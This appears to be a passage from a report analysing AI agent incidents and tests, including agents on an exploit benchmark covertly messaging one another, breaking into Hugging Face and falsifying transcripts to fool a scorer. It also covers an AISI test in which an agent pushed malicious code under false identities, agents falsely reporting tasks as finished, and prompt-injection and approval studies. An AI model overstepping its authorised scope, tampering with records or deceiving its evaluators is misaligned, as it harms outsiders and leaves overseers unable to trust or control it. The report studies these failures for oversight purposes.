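In a smaller case in Australia in August 2026, an agent handling a gym booking for an ordinary user cancelled other people's places. A customer can authorise changes only to his own booking, so the agent exceeded its scope regardless of what he had asked for. This was an error if the agent could not tell whose bookings it was changing, overreach if it cancelled them to make room, and misuse if the user had told it to push people out.

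The harm was minor compared with the loss of a database, but it fell on people who had not chosen to use an agent and could not set limits for it. The gym was in the best position to protect them, by letting people cancel only their own places. The victim in the longest of the five cases was also an outsider.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, where an agent must turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. The agent proves success by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, without direct access to the internet. Under the instructions, the agent could use only one specific flaw, and any other route would count as a failure. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses for customers to measure the models' full ability.

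Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report on its own conduct and that of its models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers what the agents did and why. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning.

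Some ExploitGym tasks appear to be impossible. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks that no model had ever solved, and agents stuck on such tasks searched for another way to pass. They had access to the same store of software packages, and on 8 July they discovered that they could use it to leave one another messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

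On 10 July, an agent found login credentials exposed on the internet for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and posted them to the board. The next day, agents exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers, took more credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used other people's exposed accounts on outside services.

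How willing the agents appear to have been depends heavily on which agents are counted. The 700 were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, but most of the others never came across the board. Among agents that used the board, the 700 made up about 58 per cent. METR also found that, of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. This last figure is the most relevant to what agents do when others are already attacking, though some may have taken part only briefly.

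METR acknowledges limits to its inquiry. OpenAI set the dates METR could examine and could remove confidential material, although METR states that it mentioned any removal important to its conclusions. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They found that its analyses tended to adopt the point of view of the agent in the transcript. METR's counts are therefore less certain than they look, and its account of the agents' motives may be too favourable.

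### Evidence of overreach

The strongest evidence of overreach is that agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and then took part in the attack. One agent reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged the same limit and continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of its task.

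METR describes one agent that refused to take part after recognising the uploads to Hugging Face as "malicious activity". Others refused only some actions. One stopped short of restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Another asked the board for permission to e-mail the owner of a private dataset, and a third agent vetoed the message as social engineering (manipulating people into giving access). So some agents could recognise a limit and keep to it, even during an attack that they also recognised as out of bounds.

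None of the agents told a human, though METR's search of the transcripts found between three and six that considered reporting what other agents were doing. Some decided that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it, and none looked for a way.

The two reports differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concludes that they attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or the records of earlier runs. About 60 were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or records. An AI system made these judgements and METR had little time to check them, but METR's account fits better with what the agents did before the attack.

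Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They did not simply submit the flags, because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of their efforts to deceive the scorer. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have received full marks just by submitting the flags.

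The agents made a serious error about the scorer, but that does not make the attack an honest mistake, even under Lim and Neo's exception, because the agents knew that Hugging Face belonged to somebody else.

The agents also tried to hide what they were doing. At least 20 per cent of the agents in METR's transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records, and about 7 per cent falsified small parts of them. They aimed nearly all of this at the automatic scorer. Agents often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks but rarely about avoiding human attention, though one disguised a hostile change to Hugging Face's code as routine diagnostics.

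OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but METR found falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both can be true only if those logs are separate from the transcripts. Anyone who plans to rely on transcripts after an incident needs to know which record is safe from tampering.

This case is worse than the disk-space agent's because it involved concealment. Anthropic's term "overeager" fits poorly here because the agent planned to deceive its examiner. OpenAI calls the conduct misaligned and classifies it as reward hacking, its term for the specification gaming described in the opening section.

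Many agents also worked for one another. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chance of passing so that the others could learn from the results. One agent, which still had a very large budget, hesitated but agreed under pressure from the others: "Sacrifice rational." This goes further than ordinary overreach because nobody had assigned these agents the tasks they were helping with.

### Evidence of faulty training

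OpenAI says training had taught the models to sacrifice their own scores for strangers. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. In approved settings, models share work through an official tool. OpenAI believes they generalised from this and, in rare cases, learned during training to set up their own channels.

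OpenAI also reviewed its training records and found cases where agents were rewarded for breaking bounds. One agent had to recreate software that it could test but not see. It obtained the hidden original, copied it and was rewarded. Another had to give a social media post a particular update time, which the website offered no way to set. It took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded.

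Such behaviour became more common during training runs that contributed to the research model. In one run, the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply.

The ExploitGym results suggest that impossible tasks triggered these habits. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to end up on the board. A less persistent model would have given up, but OpenAI had trained for persistence.

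This evidence makes training a likely cause, though OpenAI has not proved it. A habit that grows during training and later appears in an attack may have contributed to the attack, but the decisive test would be to train a similar model without those rewards and see whether it behaves differently. METR could not investigate how the behaviour arose in training because its agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. According to The Decoder, METR has argued that investigations should cover this question, including whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

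OpenAI's own evidence makes it hard to accept its description of the incident as an outlier that required a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The agents had been leaving one another messages since May, in ordinary training runs unrelated to hacking. In the first message on the board, an agent asked for a missing file of protein data.

### Evidence of negligent containment

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face, and two more signs came afterwards.

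| Date in 2026 | What staff could see | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team observed activity on the message board and forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no action |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents that were using the software store as a message board and a route into the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–7 July | Agent activity put the store out of service, and staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took the store offline, rebuilt it with fixes, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
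| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by an unidentified AI agent | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert revealed unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems | Staff found the connection, told Hugging Face and began to contain the agents |

The agents first broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, so OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own models were responsible. The damage took about two days, so in terms of Wiener's inequality, the time to notice was far longer than the time to do the damage. OpenAI did not deliberately help end the attack. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

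Hugging Face did better with less information. It detected the intrusion, reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and announced the attack without knowing whose model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

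In OpenAI's defence, it closed the weaknesses it knew about before it restarted the tests. The agents got out through a different flaw, which neither OpenAI nor the store's developer knew about. But by 5 July staff had evidence that agents in this test would seize control of whatever system they could reach. OpenAI repaired the store, then launched tens of thousands more agents on the same test, with the same impossible tasks.

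Whether this was negligence or recklessness depends on whose knowledge counts. X-corp raised the same difficulty for Critch and Russell's tree. The staff on call knew about the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of incident response were unaware of its existence or significance when they dealt with the store in early July. A company whose warnings don't get past its on-call staff can be negligent as a whole even if each person in it acted reasonably on what they knew. OpenAI concedes only that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

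OpenAI also had better safeguards available. It was already using AI systems to monitor the written reasoning of its internal coding agents, but it had focused less on research runs. It now says its expanded monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In preliminary experiments after the incident, agents were also more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software that customers use. OpenAI designed these checks after it knew what to look for, so the results probably overstate how well the safeguards would have worked. Still, monitoring can easily catch agents that write "outside intended scope" in plain English.

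### Sorting the Hugging Face attack

Malice and misuse are easy to rule out in the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said his company strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent". Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI also did not misuse its models, because it was using them for what the test was meant to measure.

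The answer to the third question is yes for both the people and the agents. OpenAI unintentionally set impossible tasks and failed to contain the agents that received them. The agents misjudged the scorer and, in the period METR examined, never found a general way past it.

The fourth question, which is about success, is hard to apply to that last failure. The disk-space agent did free space, as the technician had asked. The Hugging Face agents were told to exploit a particular flaw, and many had tasks that no model has ever solved that way. They succeeded instead at breaking into another company. For a run of several days, the question makes sense only if it applies to each major step as well as to the whole task. The answer for the break-in is yes, because nobody had authorised it and the people in charge of the agents did not know it was happening.

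The causes also contributed to one another. OpenAI says that the research agents that set up July's message board had trained while the earlier board and the route to the internet were open. The containment lapse that staff noticed in May had therefore become part of the models' training by July. Shutting the earlier board down when the internal team first saw it would have made the test better contained and perhaps the model better behaved.

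## What controlled tests show

Experimenters can keep a task the same, change one condition and compare the results, which nobody can do with a real incident. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, combined impossible tasks, persistent agents and weak containment, and we can't tell from the records what would have happened if one of them had been missing.

For the disk-space case, experimenters might build a copy of the server and run the agent on it many times. They could have the user order the folder's destruction in some runs, hide an attacker's instruction in a file in others, and leave malice out of the rest. If the agent still deleted the folder when nobody wanted it to, they could add a clear label to the folder or a rule against touching customer data. The label should stop an agent that had mistaken the folder for a leftover copy, and the rule should stop one that knew what the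 folder was but assumed it had permission. If the agent deleted the folder despite both, neither ignorance nor a vague order would explain it. The experimenters could also vary human oversight by having a person approve each command.

Published tests usually vary only one or two of these conditions, and they often change the task at the same time.

### Harmful orders and harmless ones

OS-Harm (Kuntz et al., 2025) is a benchmark that tests several sources of harm side by side, using 150 tasks for agents that read a computer's screen and work its mouse and keyboard. In one group of tasks, the user asks for something harmful. In another, the request is harmless but the agent encounters a prompt injection. In the third, nobody wants harm, and the test is whether the agent causes it anyway. Because the tasks differ between groups, a higher score in one may only mean that its tasks were easier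 to get wrong.

OS-Harm's scores are out of date because they come from 2025 models, and results on prompt injection have changed quickly since then. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for attackers who get several tries at an agent in a web browser. These attackers succeeded in 49.36 per cent of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 1.29 per cent against its successor, Sonnet 4.6.

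Later models did better still. Trajectory Labs, a company, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each on software current in July 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode. With the automatic checks off, the rates were 0.09 per cent for the Claude models and 19.03 per cent for Sol, so most of Claude's resistance came from the models themselves. Anthropic commissioned the test, so the comparison calls for some caution. If the 72 scenarios were a random sample, a score of zero would still be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with successful attacks in about 4 per cent of new scenarios.

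Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) focused on harmless requests in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*. In each of the 300 tasks in their benchmark, OS-BLIND, the user asks for something ordinary. In 159 tasks, the danger is already in the agent's environment, such as a web page that imitates a login form to steal passwords. In the other 141, carrying out the task causes the harm, as when an agent forwards a document that contains confidential credentials. Malice can still be involved when the request is harmless, since somebody built the false login page. The second group comes closer to isolating error and overreach.

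Claude 4.5 Sonnet did harm on 73 per cent of the tasks and Claude 4.5 Opus on about 48 per cent. Most of the open-source agents exceeded 90 per cent, and none ever explicitly refused. These figures overstate how often a single run does harm, because Ding and colleagues ran each task three times and counted it as harmful if any run did harm. If the runs of a task are independent, a score of 73 per cent could mean a chance of harm as low as 35 per cent in a single run, since 1 − 0.65³ ≈ 0.73.

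In the most useful comparison in OS-BLIND, Ding and colleagues kept the computer the same but reworded the harmless instructions as openly malicious ones, and the rate of harm fell substantially. Agents trained to refuse bad requests apparently recognise a user's malice more easily than a danger nobody has mentioned. The comparison is imperfect because it changes the whole wording of the request as well as the intent. *SEAM* (2026), a later benchmark, moves a single sentence and leaves everything on the computer as it was. Its hazards are everyday ones, such as allergies and drug interactions, which the agent can notice only by combining two facts that seem harmless on their own.

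Ding and colleagues also found that refusals came mostly in the first few steps and rarely later. Overreach often comes late in a task, so early refusals would often miss it. The disk-space agent began with temporary files, and a check only at the start would have found nothing wrong.

Dividing the work among several models increased the harm. In one arrangement, where one model split the job into pieces and another carried them out, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate of harm rose from 73 to 92.7 per cent. No single piece looked harmful, and the model carrying them out could not work out the original purpose even when it saw the pieces together. The spies who used Claude Code in 2025 divided up their attacks to get the same effect.

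Averaged over six agents, the rate of harm on OS-BLIND was 3.8 times the rate on OS-Harm. The tasks differ, so this does not mean that harmless requests are 3.8 times as dangerous as the mixture in OS-Harm. *SEAM* avoids comparing rates across benchmarks for this reason. Designers also choose tasks that bring out the behaviour they are looking for. *Just Do It!?* (2025), which tests whether agents pursue a goal regardless of context, describes refining its 90 tasks through pilot runs until they reliably produced this behaviour. A high failure rate on such tasks shows that agents can fail in this way, but how much this matters to an ordinary user depends on how often such tasks come up.

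### Two weeks with live agents

A benchmark tests only for the dangers its designers thought of. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) instead gave six agents real tools and invited 20 AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 and had e-mail accounts, a chat server, persistent memory and virtual machines on which they could run any command.

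Shapira and colleagues describe 11 cases. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed private information, wasted computing resources in loops and passed unsafe practices to one another. One agent was trying to keep something confidential but had no tool set up for deleting e-mail, so it disabled its whole e-mail program without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone. This was an error, because it did not reliably achieve the agent's aim, and it was also far out of proportion to the problem. In several other cases, agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished.

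These agents did damage with little autonomy. They could start work on their own through a regular check-in or a scheduler, but they rarely used either to pursue a goal and went back to asking people for instructions, even when told to act independently. The scheduling software was faulty for part of the study, but the agents behaved the same way after the researchers repaired it. Shapira and colleagues judge that the agents could carry out well-defined subtasks but could not reliably recognize when a job was beyond them and a person should take over. An agent that seldom acts without being asked can still cause harm if it cannot identify whose instructions to follow or when to stop.

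The study can't show how often agents fail, because the participants were looking for failures and a single example was enough to establish one. Shapira and colleagues also describe unsuccessful attempts to elicit failures, including one in which an agent refused to help forge the sender of an e-mail. Their experiment took place in early 2026, and agents took much more initiative in tests later that year.

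### Going out of bounds to finish

*Agent Meltdowns* (2026) includes a small experiment that comes close to varying persistence alone. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the same tasks in 40 runs with a setting that keeps it pursuing a goal and 40 runs without it. The researchers found behaviour they graded as medium or high in severity in 53 of the 80 runs. The setting raised the number of instances of such behaviour from 39 to 52 and the number that succeeded from 26 to 35. About two thirds succeeded either way, so the setting seems to have made the agent try more often without raising its success rate. The experiment covered only four environments, and the difference of 13 instances could be partly chance.

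The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures what it calls cheating, which is very close to overreach. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the definition as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve the task's goal. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. Every model that AISI tested for cheating attempted it. AISI also found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning and did not reliably admit it when asked. This leaves little evidence for judging whether Lim and Neo's exception for false beliefs applies.

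AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which agents had to solve a security challenge inside a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them access to the live internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests. In ten of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet that targeted real people and organisations.

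| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm to anyone.

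Nine of the 43 runs is 21 per cent, but that overstates how often Mythos 5 independently decided to do this. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. Later agents found and used public messages and accounts that an earlier agent had left, so the runs influenced one another. AISI also had not designed the runs to measure overreach.

The agents' instructions were partly to blame. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain what internet use was allowed. AISI had opened the connection so that the agents could download tools. Some prompts also contained an error that made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. But AISI found the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed, and permission to download tools cannot sensibly be read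 as permission to deceive a stranger. By Qu and colleagues' definition, this behaviour was overreach.

The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI didn't discover it until 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. Nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the runs. AISI stopped everything within about an hour of the alert.

AISI later studied the same sort of behaviour in a closed simulation, where it could vary the instructions without endangering anyone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results. With its cyber classifiers off, GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on outside software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. Even when AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope,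 Astra occasionally completed such an attack, so vague instructions can't be the whole explanation.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. An agent that asks for permission has recognised that it may not have it, so these cases are hard to explain by ignorance. A human contractor who received that answer might also think the client had left the decision to him, but the reply would not count as approval under Lim and Neo's limits on a general go-ahead.

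AISI's result seems to contradict OpenAI, which describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares OpenAI's own figures for the two models. In a test with a decoy target, built around the same exercise as the Hugging Face attack, misconduct fell from 55.4 per cent for Sol to zero for Astra. In simulated coding work, the most serious kind of misconduct fell by only about half, and milder kinds fell only slightly. The post concludes that OpenAI trained Astra out of the failures it knew about without fixing the underlying problem.

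That would explain the pattern, but the post goes too far in claiming that little else could. AISI's 29.2 per cent figure is for completed attacks, which take skill as well as willingness. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later test in which models were assigned to break into a simulated network. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. If both models tried unrequested attacks equally often, Astra would still complete more of them. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in more unsanctioned activity in general, some of which, such as inventing false identities, takes little technical ability.

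### Erratic agents and consistently wrong ones

The tests so far count harmful acts. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, instead ask whether a model's failures follow a pattern. They give a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is how widely its results scatter around their own average. Hägele and colleagues interpret bias as consistent pursuit of a wrong goal and variance as the sort of unpredictable misbehaviour that leads to industrial accidents. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence":

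error-incoherence = total variance ÷ total error

It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures cancel out on average.

Suppose the right amount of disk space to free is 10 gigabytes, and each of three invented agents has two equally likely results.

| Agent | Space freed (gigabytes) | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 14 or 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
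| Mixed | 12 or 16 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Erratic | 6 or 14 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |

The mixed agent's average of 14 is 4 too many, so its squared bias is 16. Each result is 2 away from that average, so the variance is 4, and variance's share of the total error is 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2. The consistent and erratic agents have the same total error but need different fixes. Someone has to correct the consistent agent's target for how much to delete, whereas averaging several of the erratic agent's answers would bring the estimate close to 10.

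Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. They usually sampled at least 30 answers to each question. They mainly found that errors become more incoherent as models reason for longer or take more actions. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but their incoherence stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. They predict that future AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

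Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question to check whether long attempts are more incoherent only because hard questions take longer. The longer attempts were still more incoherent, with about the same accuracy. Yet incoherence fell when models were allowed a larger budget for reasoning. This suggests that some attempts may run long because they have already gone wrong.

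Error-incoherence can also rise when a model becomes less erratic. If an improved version of the mixed agent freed 10 or 12 gigabytes, its squared bias and its variance would both be 1. Its incoherence would rise from 0.2 to 0.5 even though its variance had fallen by three quarters.

The measure separates incompetence from a wrong goal only roughly. An agent that misreads the same folder name every time has high bias and no wrong goal at all. The opposite problem affects overreach. Suppose we score a run as 1 if the agent makes an unauthorised attack and 0 if it does not, with 0 as the right result. If each run has the same chance *p* of an attack, the squared bias is *p*², the variance is *p*(1 − *p*) and the total error is *p*, so

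error-incoherence = *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *p* = 1 − *p*

At Astra's rate of 29.2 per cent, the measure would attribute about 71 per cent of the error to variance, even though each completed attack required a long series of steps towards one end. An agent can act purposefully throughout a run and still be inconsistent from one run to the next. The finding of Hägele and colleagues is good evidence that repeated attempts often differ, but weaker evidence that any particular attempt will be aimless.

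### People who approve commands

Oversight can fail even when a person has to approve every command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

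Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6 per cent, blocked the command they reviewed. The classifier that Anthropic uses in auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that testers had approved. It missed 6 that testers had blocked. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, which is less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone.

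The testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Habit is the obvious explanation, and it fits the very high approval rates in Anthropic's ordinary sessions. But Anthropic does not report whether it randomised when the dangerous request appeared. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

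The testers also had less reason to be careful than most users. They were not working on their own projects, and a paid participant loses nothing if a test machine breaks. A programmer working on his company's only copy of a database might well read more closely. The classifier's result is limited too, because Anthropic gives no figure for harmless commands blocked in this experiment, and a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100 per cent. Anthropic was also testing a product it was about to make the default.

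Even with these reservations, the result should worry anyone who relies on an approval button. If testers had blocked three times as many dangerous commands, they would still have let through more than half. The experiment applies to all four sources of harm, because an inattentive reviewer will approve a saboteur's command or an agent's honest mistake as readily as an overreach. People can still provide useful oversight, as the maintainer did when he refused Mythos 5's code, but he was looking at one suspicious proposal and had not just approved fifty others.

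### What an agent makes of a test

All these experiments depend on agents behaving in a test as they would elsewhere. AISI describes "evaluation awareness", in which a model recognises that someone is testing it and changes its behaviour as a result. AISI considers this the main limitation of its work on Astra, according to Help Net Security.

A model that detects a test might behave better than usual, or it might behave worse if it thinks the targets are imaginary and nobody can be hurt. Astra's 29.2 per cent could therefore be too high or too low an estimate of what it would do under the same instructions outside a simulation. Mythos 5 had live internet access, but AISI still cannot tell when it understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed that it was in a fictional exercise.

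AISI also tested with safeguards off, so its rates do not describe what customers would see. This is the right way to find out what a model will attempt, but the chance of harm in use also depends on how many attempts the safeguards would stop. Multiplying the attempt rate by the share of attempts that safeguards miss is reliable only if they work equally well on every kind of attempt, and they may miss an agent that invents a new route.

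Researchers can only write tests for failures they have thought of. AISI found earlier incidents useful in assessing Astra, but it regards spotting failures unseen in previous models as an urgent open problem.

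## What incident counts and expert surveys show

Incident databases can include harms that no test designer predicted, because people add events after they happen. But someone has to notice and report each event, and then an editor or a program has to classify its cause. The sources of harm that appear most often in the databases are the ones people report most, which may not be the most common or the most dangerous.

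### Nine thousand incidents

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combines three public databases into a list of 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. Editors choose the entries for two of them, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, which together supplied 2,872 incidents. The other 6,129 came from an OECD monitor that gathers news reports automatically.

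Claude Opus 5.5 labelled every incident using its record and the linked articles, and had to support each label with a quotation. Its labels for a sample of 100 incidents closely matched a human coder's (Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

To separate intended use from misuse, the model first wrote down the provider's stated purpose for the system. It then labelled the incident "within purpose" if someone was using the system for that purpose, even if the system made an error, and "misuse" if someone was using it for anything else, even if it worked as designed. The model also recorded whether the organisation running the system, a user, or a third party such as an attacker had misused it. By these rules, the office manager in the opening section misused his agent and the technician did not.

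Allmendinger and colleagues release these labels with their data, but their paper gives no overall share for misuse. The closest figures are by type of risk, with "Malicious actors and misuse" accounting for 43 per cent of the 9,001 incidents and "AI system safety" for 13 per cent. The first category covers only people who deliberately use AI to do harm, so it excludes careless misuse like the manager's.

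The safety category has separate headings for systems that pursue an objective against their users' intent and for systems that fail at their task. The instructions classify wrong actions as failures, and one of their examples is an agent that deletes files. The disk-space agent could therefore be counted as incapable, even though it did exactly what it set out to do.

Another label records whether a person could review or stop the system's action. It doesn't measure unbounded autonomy either, because a chatbot's bad answer counts as "human-out-of-the-loop" if nobody checked it before the user read it.

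### What companies warn investors about

The study mainly aimed to compare incidents with company warnings. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, must tell investors about risks that could matter to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues found 1,901 incidents in which such a company had provided or run the AI system and had filed reports both before and after the incident. They then checked whether the reports mentioned that type of risk.

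For 950 of the incidents, about half, the company didn't mention the risk either before or after the incident. It mentioned the risk both before and after 845 incidents, only after 99, and only before seven. Companies reported just 33 of the incidents themselves.

Companies are much more likely to disclose system failures than harms to the public. Their filings covered 67 per cent of system failures (including attacks on AI systems), 58 per cent of fraud cases, and only 2 per cent of harms such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that fraud usually costs the victim rather than the company, since the law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

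Even the 67 per cent figure is generous, because very general warnings counted as disclosure. Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" qualified for an incident in which its Bing chatbot made things up.

Restricting the study to registered companies also changed the mix of harms. Malicious use fell from 43 per cent of all incidents to 8 per cent of the 1,901, while system safety rose from 13 to 30 per cent. The filter kept about half of the safety incidents but only about 4 per cent of the malicious ones. People who run voice-cloning scams do not file reports with a financial regulator, and the records name no responsible organisation for 1,706 of the 3,828 malicious incidents. The 1,901 incidents would therefore be a misleading picture of AI harm in general, because they make malice look like a minor problem.

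### Human or machine, intended or not

The AI Incident Database publishes incident counts based on the three causal questions that Slattery and colleagues ask. By July 2026, a program had classified 988 of the database's more than 1,600 incidents.

| Question | Answer | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| What caused it? | AI system | 699 | 71% |
| | Human | 281 | 28% |
| | Other | 8 | 1% |
| Was it intentional? | No | 560 | 57% |
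| | Yes | 416 | 42% |
| | Other | 12 | 1% |

In these figures, the harm attributed to AI systems can include harm that people intended, because the definition of an AI cause includes generating harmful content. If a fraudster orders a fake video, the classifier can name the AI system as the cause and still call the result intentional, although the intention was the fraudster's. Only 289 incidents have a cause other than an AI system, so at least 127 of the 416 intentional ones must be attributed to AI, but this is not evidence that the AI systems were malicious.

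The MIT AI Risk Repository's tracker classifies the same database with its own program. It tags about half of all incidents as intentional, and malicious actors are its largest category, mostly because of fraud and scams. In its data, the shares of intentional and human-caused incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to lack of capability fell.

The share of reports that concern incapable systems can fall even as their number rises. According to *Time* reporter Booth (2026), reports of AI incidents grew by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024. Suppose 40 of 100 reports concern incapable systems in one year, and 50 of 150 the next. Their share has fallen from 40 to 33 per cent, but their number has risen by a quarter. Systems that make video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents, and a surge in deepfakes would reduce every other category's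 share even if nothing else changed.

### How an event becomes an entry

Databases also differ in what they count as a single event. The OECD's monitor records "hazards", which could lead to harm, as well as incidents. One entry, *Anthropic Introduces Claude Code 'Auto Mode' with Safety Guardrails*, covers a product launch that had harmed nobody. The monitor's program labelled ten articles about the launch separately, five as evidence of a hazard and five as background information. Allmendinger and colleagues screened out hazards before counting, but a careless user of the monitor might not.

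A single entry can also cover many cases. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, collected nearly 700 cases of AI systems defying or deceiving people, and the OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) records them all as one entry.

The number of incidents added to a database in a given period can also differ from the number that occurred then. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, but Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that some came from editors working through older reports.

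Counts of users' own complaints are much larger. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms, written between January 2025 and June 2026. Some describe problems that seldom make the news, such as agents breaching their users' privacy. Others express fears about AI. In a check of 100 posts, about three in ten of those the model had selected did not qualify. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and American, so Rowe and colleagues treat the posts as early warnings rather than a measure of how common each harm is.

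### Counting agents that disobey

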